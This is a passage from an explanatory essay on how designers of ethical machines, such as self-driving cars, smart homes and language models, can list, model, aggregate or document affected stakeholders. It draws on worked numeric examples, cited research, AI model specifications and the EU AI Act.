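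Under the Golden Rule, adding a model can still change how the machine treats everyone else. In the invented figures for the lane closure, a tolerance of 3 permits both actions, so the car chooses CONTINUE and the driver behind it gains 1 point. Suppose an engineer adds a cyclist who would lose 5 points from CONTINUE and nothing from ALLOW. The car then has to choose ALLOW, and the driver behind waits longer and loses 3 points, even though that driver's model and check haven't changed.

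Adding a stakeholder may also mean revising the models of the existing ones. In the previous section, adding the pedestrian doubled the machine's states from 100 to 200. This increased each existing party's correspondence function from 10,000 entries to 20,000, and its impact function from 100 million to 400 million. Motorists often brake for pedestrians, so the engineer will probably have to revise the motorists' model rather than fill in the new entries by assuming that motorists behave the same way whether or not a pedestrian is there.

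## Options between naming no one and modelling everyone

Naming a stakeholder takes a moment, but modelling one can take months. A designer can therefore keep the list and avoid much of the work by modelling only some of the parties named, or by modelling some of them in little detail. Each option keeps some of the benefits that Nashed and colleagues claim for explicit lists and loses others.

### List everyone, model some, record the rest

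For small problems, Nashed and colleagues suggest that developers write the most extensive model they can and then choose subsets of it to solve. This lets anyone see what the developers removed and support or criticize the choice. Most problems are too large for this, so developers have to put their simplifications in writing.

A useful written record would explain how the machine might affect each omitted party, why the model leaves that party out, what protects it instead, and what would make the developers reconsider. Nashed and colleagues also propose research into what designers tend to leave out. They ask whether the missing factor represents a social group or a knock-on effect, and whether it is hard to measure or would make the model too large, which could help to sort the reasons for omitting it. These reasons are not equally good, since a factor that is hard to measure may still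 matter most to the person concerned.

Developers can also check whether an omission could change the result. Let dⱼ be the most that omitted party j's expected welfare could differ between any two actions in a given state. The action with the highest utilitarian total stays the best if

its lead over every other action > Σ dⱼ over all omitted parties

In the invented figures for the lane closure, ALLOW led by 2 points. Three omitted parties with at most 0.5 points each at stake could not reverse that lead, but five could. Under the Golden Rule, omitting a party is harmless if no permitted action could harm it by more than the tolerance. Both checks need only an upper limit on the effect on each party, which is easier to estimate than a full impact function.

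This method still protects against forgetting people and exposes assumptions about who matters, but it gives up accuracy for everyone without a model. The planner doesn't use the record, so an omitted cyclist is no safer than a forgotten one unless a separate rule protects them.

### One model per class, with a count

A car can use a single model for all cyclists and multiply the result by the number its sensors detect. This loses nothing if the cyclists are alike and in the same situation, as the section on accuracy explained, but otherwise the designer has to decide which cyclist the model describes.

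Suppose two of ten cyclists lose 6 points each under CONTINUE and the other eight lose nothing. A model of the average cyclist, who loses 1.2 points, gives the correct total of 12, but a Golden Rule test with a tolerance of 2 then misses the two large losses. A model of the worst-affected cyclist gives the right Golden Rule verdict but a total of 60, which is five times too high. A designer who wants to apply both tests therefore needs two models of the class.

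The utilitarian total also depends on an accurate count. If CONTINUE leads by 2 points with no cyclists present and each cyclist favours ALLOW by 0.5, the fifth cyclist reverses the verdict. A car that detects only three of the five wrongly chooses CONTINUE. The Golden Rule is less sensitive to this error, because detecting one badly affected cyclist is enough.

Class models keep much of the protection against forgetting stakeholders, and an engineer writes each one only once. They ignore differences between people in the same class, and they don't help anyone whose class is missing from the list.

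### Calculate once and store a rule

A machine that keeps meeting the same situation can work out the best action once and save it. Stenseke and Balkenius tested this in a simulation with ten situations, each offering several actions. Every action had a fixed value, chosen at random between −40 and +40, which a program could discover only by trying the action. The researchers ran three programs for 300 decisions each and counted the steps each one took.

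| Program | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ConsExplore | Try every action, then compare all the saved values at each decision | Finds the best actions, but slowly |
| ConsExploit | Repeat any action already known to have a positive value | Much faster, but settles for acceptable actions |
| ConsExploreDeo | Search like ConsExplore, then save the best action as a rule | Finds the best actions with one twentieth of ConsExplore's resources |

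The hybrid in the last row combines consequentialist calculation with a deontological rule of the form "in situation X, do Y". Its saving comes from not comparing actions, so the figure of one twentieth would change with the number of actions to compare. The programs also learn by doing, so a program has to perform an action to learn that it is worth −40. For this reason, Stenseke and Balkenius recommend exploration only where no action would be devastating. A car would therefore have to explore in simulation.

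The experiment didn't test what happens when a new party appears, because each simulated action had one fixed value that wasn't divided among parties. But the programs' instructions show what would happen. Suppose the hybrid has compared the lane-closure totals, −12 for ALLOW and −14 for CONTINUE, and saved the rule "ALLOW". A cyclist then arrives who would lose 3 points from ALLOW and nothing from CONTINUE. The totals become −15 and −14, but the car still chooses ALLOW because the program checks for a saved rule before comparing values.

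ConsExplore would also miss the cyclist, since it measures each value only once and saves it. But if an engineer corrected the saved values, ConsExplore would switch actions at its next decision, whereas the hybrid would follow the old rule until someone deleted it.

A designer could reduce this risk by storing, with each rule, the parties included in the calculation and the winning action's lead. When the car detects anyone else, the rule may no longer hold, so the car has to check it. The Golden Rule requires checking only the newcomer's loss, while act utilitarianism requires comparing the newcomer's stake with the stored lead, which is 2 points here.

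Stored rules stay as accurate as the original calculation as long as circumstances don't change. But without the extra information, their assumptions are hidden again, and someone who reads "ALLOW" can't tell whose welfare the designer counted.

### Model each person, then merge the models

At the other extreme, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, modelled 1,303,778 people using 18,254,285 answers from the Moral Machine, each a choice between two possible crashes. They intended their system only for cases in which every technical and legal solution had failed.

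Each possible outcome x has 23 features, such as whether the victims are passengers and how many belong to each of 20 character types. As in the food charity's algorithm, voter i's model is a set of weights, βᵢ, that scores each outcome as βᵢ · x. A car has no time to consult 1.3 million models in an emergency, so the researchers averaged them in advance:

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N

The car then chooses the outcome with the highest β̄ · x. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, once the models are merged, this outcome would win under the most common voting rules, so the car doesn't need to hold a vote.

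To test the merged model, Noothigattu and colleagues compared its choices with an estimated vote among the individual models in 3,000 dilemmas. The two agreed in 98.2 per cent of cases with two possible outcomes and 95.1 per cent with ten. These figures show how closely the merged model matches the vote, not whether the individual models were right. Each individual model's 23 weights were estimated from about 14 answers, which Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge may be too few. They point to later work that improved predictions with a form of partial pooling.

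The system models each of the 1.3 million voters who supply its norms, but it represents everyone at risk only crudely, as counts of character types. The features include gender and profession but not the probability or degree of harm.

Averaging also disadvantages minorities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences. They treat a group's weights as an arrow. The wider the angle φ between the two arrows, the more often the groups disagree. If the minority's share of the population is α, the averaged arrow lies at an angle δ from the majority's, where

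tan δ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

and the minority gets its way in a fraction δ/φ of disputes. For a minority of 30 per cent, this gives:

| Share of cases the groups dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 50% | 26% |
| 67% | 21% |
| 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than its 30 per cent share, and it does worst when the groups disagree most. Averaging still serves it better than a majority vote on each case, which would give it nothing. But the majority can also misreport its preferences to cancel out the minority's influence. Feffer and colleagues showed that when both groups can misreport, the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither group gains by changing its report. One alternative is to use only the model of a person picked at random. That gives the minority a chance proportionate to its size and gives nobody a reason to lie,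 but it leaves a momentous decision to luck.

Later researchers have moved towards keeping several models instead of one. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) uses Moral Machine data to build one model per country and then lets the countries vote. It warns that the results don't show such models are fit for real use. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes similar developments in AI training, including a separate reward model for each segment of the population and small adjustments that fit a shared model to each user.

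A merged model is as fast as a single model and gives everyone consulted some influence. However, the designer can't tell who disagreed without also keeping the individual models.

### Store a theory for each party

A person may hold millions of specific moral opinions. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) estimates that storing them all would take gigabytes per stakeholder, while a general theory from which a machine could derive them would take a few kilobytes. The paper didn't measure either figure, but its example files are only about twenty lines long. At 5 kilobytes each, the theories of 1,000 people would take up 5 megabytes.

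Each file specifies the party on whose behalf the machine reasons, the kinds of being that count morally (humans, other animals, nature or other sentient beings), whether consequences matter, and a list of principles. It also sets how much weight the machine gives to requests from people affected by alcohol, other substances or events such as a bereavement. The format supports several theories, including utilitarianism, egoism, Kantianism and a Christian theory based on the Ten Commandments.

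Rautenbach and Keet applied these four theories to the smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. They concluded that an egoist family's home should tell the parents, and that under the other three theories it should tell the police. In the utilitarian argument, calling the police harms the family but benefits the public, and the benefit outweighs the harm because the public has more members. Nobody estimates how much the teenager would lose, and she has no file of her own because the home reasons for the family as a whole.

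A short theory also leaves many decisions to the program that applies it. In another example, Mia, an alcoholic, asks a care robot for a drink. The Commandments don't mention drunkenness, so Rautenbach and Keet conclude that the robot may comply or refuse. The Commandments don't mention marijuana either, yet here they conclude that the home should call the police. Their work defines the file format and illustrates how a machine might reason from it, but doesn't include a finished program that could settle such questions consistently.

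This method makes each party's moral assumptions easy to inspect. But the files describe norm sources, and knowing that a cyclist believes in Kantian ethics doesn't help a car predict how a merge would affect the cyclist.

### Name classes in prose

Developers of language models can describe stakeholders in ordinary language. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, distinguishes "principals", whose instructions Claude should follow, from other people whose interests it should still consider. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude, and users. If Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. The distinction between principals and other people closely matches the one between norm sources and affected parties.

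OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, similarly ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It protects people outside the conversation mostly through rules for particular groups or interests, such as privacy and the rights of artists.

Describing stakeholders in prose takes far less work than writing value functions, and anyone can read the description and notice a missing class of stakeholder. A language model can also apply the description to people it never mentions. If a landlord asks for a letter telling a tenant to leave, the tenant is plainly a third party. But the model has to infer that the tenant may have children, and the language model in the earlier comparison recognized vulnerability less well than people did.

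A designer using a planner can prove that every response passes a moral test and calculate how much is lost by complying, but neither is possible when the guidance is written in prose. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh matters such as how severe a harm is and how many people it affects, but doesn't assign them fixed numbers. The relative weight of the landlord's and the tenant's interests is therefore implicit in each answer.

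### What the law and standards ask for

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain organizations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must identify the categories of people and groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to each, and what they will do if those risks materialize, including how they will handle complaints. They then report the results to a regulator.

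These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to the systems that Article 27 covers.

Article 27 requires a list of classes but does not require the machine to model them, so it resembles the method of listing everyone and modelling some. The duty falls on the organization that uses the system, often after another company has finished designing it, when a missing class is harder to add. Article 27 would not cover the car at the lane closure, because the Act leaves cars mostly to vehicle-safety law.

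ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is an international standard on assessing the impact of AI systems. It gives guidance on considering the individuals, groups and societies that a system's intended and foreseeable uses could affect. It also covers when to carry out an assessment and how to document it. The standard is voluntary, but a car company could follow it during design, when a list of affected parties can still influence which ones the company models.

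### The lane closure, party by party

A designer can combine these methods. One reasonable allocation for the lane closure is:

| Party | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Motorists | Full model for each nearby vehicle | Positions in the queue differ, and engineers can copy one template |
| Cyclists | Class model, based on the worst-affected cyclist | The car knows their position but nothing about them as individuals |
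| Pedestrians | Fixed rule: keep clear of any person or unidentified object near the path | The harm is too severe to trade for time, and the software may misclassify someone |
| Road workers | Fixed rule: never enter the work area or merge towards a worker | Same severity, and the barriers show where to expect them |
| Ambulances | Fixed rule: take the action that lets the ambulance through sooner | Avoids estimating a patient's welfare in motorists' points |
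| Shops | Recorded omission | One merge has no measurable effect on their income |

The Golden Rule suits the modelled parties because it doesn't add a cyclist's injuries to motorists' waiting times. A designer still has to set a tolerance for each class, since a loss of the same size may be trivial if it is a delay but serious if it is an injury.

The fixed rules can conflict. If the ambulance is in the closing lane, the car should choose ALLOW. If the ambulance is queuing behind the car, ALLOW would delay it, so the car should choose CONTINUE. But if a worker is standing where the car would merge, the rule for workers forbids CONTINUE. The designer has to rank the rules, and should probably put the worker first because a collision is worse than a short delay, though the patient in the ambulance might disagree with that ranking.

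The ambulance rule can also conflict with the Golden Rule. In the earlier figures, ALLOW left the driver behind the car 3 points worse off. At a tolerance of 2, the test would forbid ALLOW while the ambulance rule required it, so no policy would pass. The designer therefore has to suspend the driver's protection when an ambulance is waiting, and record that too.

Fixed rules also require computation. To apply them, the planner has to track whether a pedestrian is near, whether a worker is near, and whether an ambulance is absent, in the closing lane, or behind. That makes 12 combinations, which could multiply the computation for each motorist by up to 144 under the Golden Rule bound. An engineer could instead apply the rules in a separate program that overrides the planner, but then the planner couldn't account for the overrides in advance.

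The entry for shops should include an estimate of how much a merge affects the shopkeeper. If a merge changes the shopkeeper's welfare by at most 0.001 points, leaving the shopkeeper out can't change which option scores higher when one leads by 2 points. But a fleet that makes 10,000 merges a day past the shop could lower the shopkeeper's welfare by up to 10 points a day. The designer should send this entry to whoever sets policy for the fleet, and review it when the fleet grows.

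### Is disclosure enough?

Nashed and colleagues ask when developers may approximate an ethical theory, given that the theory is partly meant to stop them cutting corners. As with implicit moral communities, they require developers to communicate the shortcomings and assumptions clearly. They would like standards similar to those for informing consumers about a product's testing and hazards. They observe that designers rarely explain or justify such choices to users.

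Disclosure helps people who can act on it. A regulator who learns that a car has no model of cyclists can refuse to approve it, and a buyer can choose another car. The cyclist can't avoid meeting the car and probably never sees the disclosure, and an infant or a deer couldn't read it. But others can act on their behalf. For example, a cycling organization could use a published record to demand a minimum passing distance, which would be much harder if the company kept its omissions secret.

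Clear communication therefore seems necessary but not sufficient. Warning cyclists that a car ignores them doesn't make the car pass them more safely. A stricter condition would let developers leave a party without a model or a protective rule only if they can show that the party's largest possible loss is small, even over repeated encounters. Omitting the shop would meet this condition for a single car but perhaps not for a large fleet. Omitting cyclists would fail it even if the company announced the omission on every vehicle.

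Neither condition covers people nobody thought of, because developers can't disclose an omission they haven't noticed. A published way to complain, with someone responsible for updating the list, would at least let those people report the omission.
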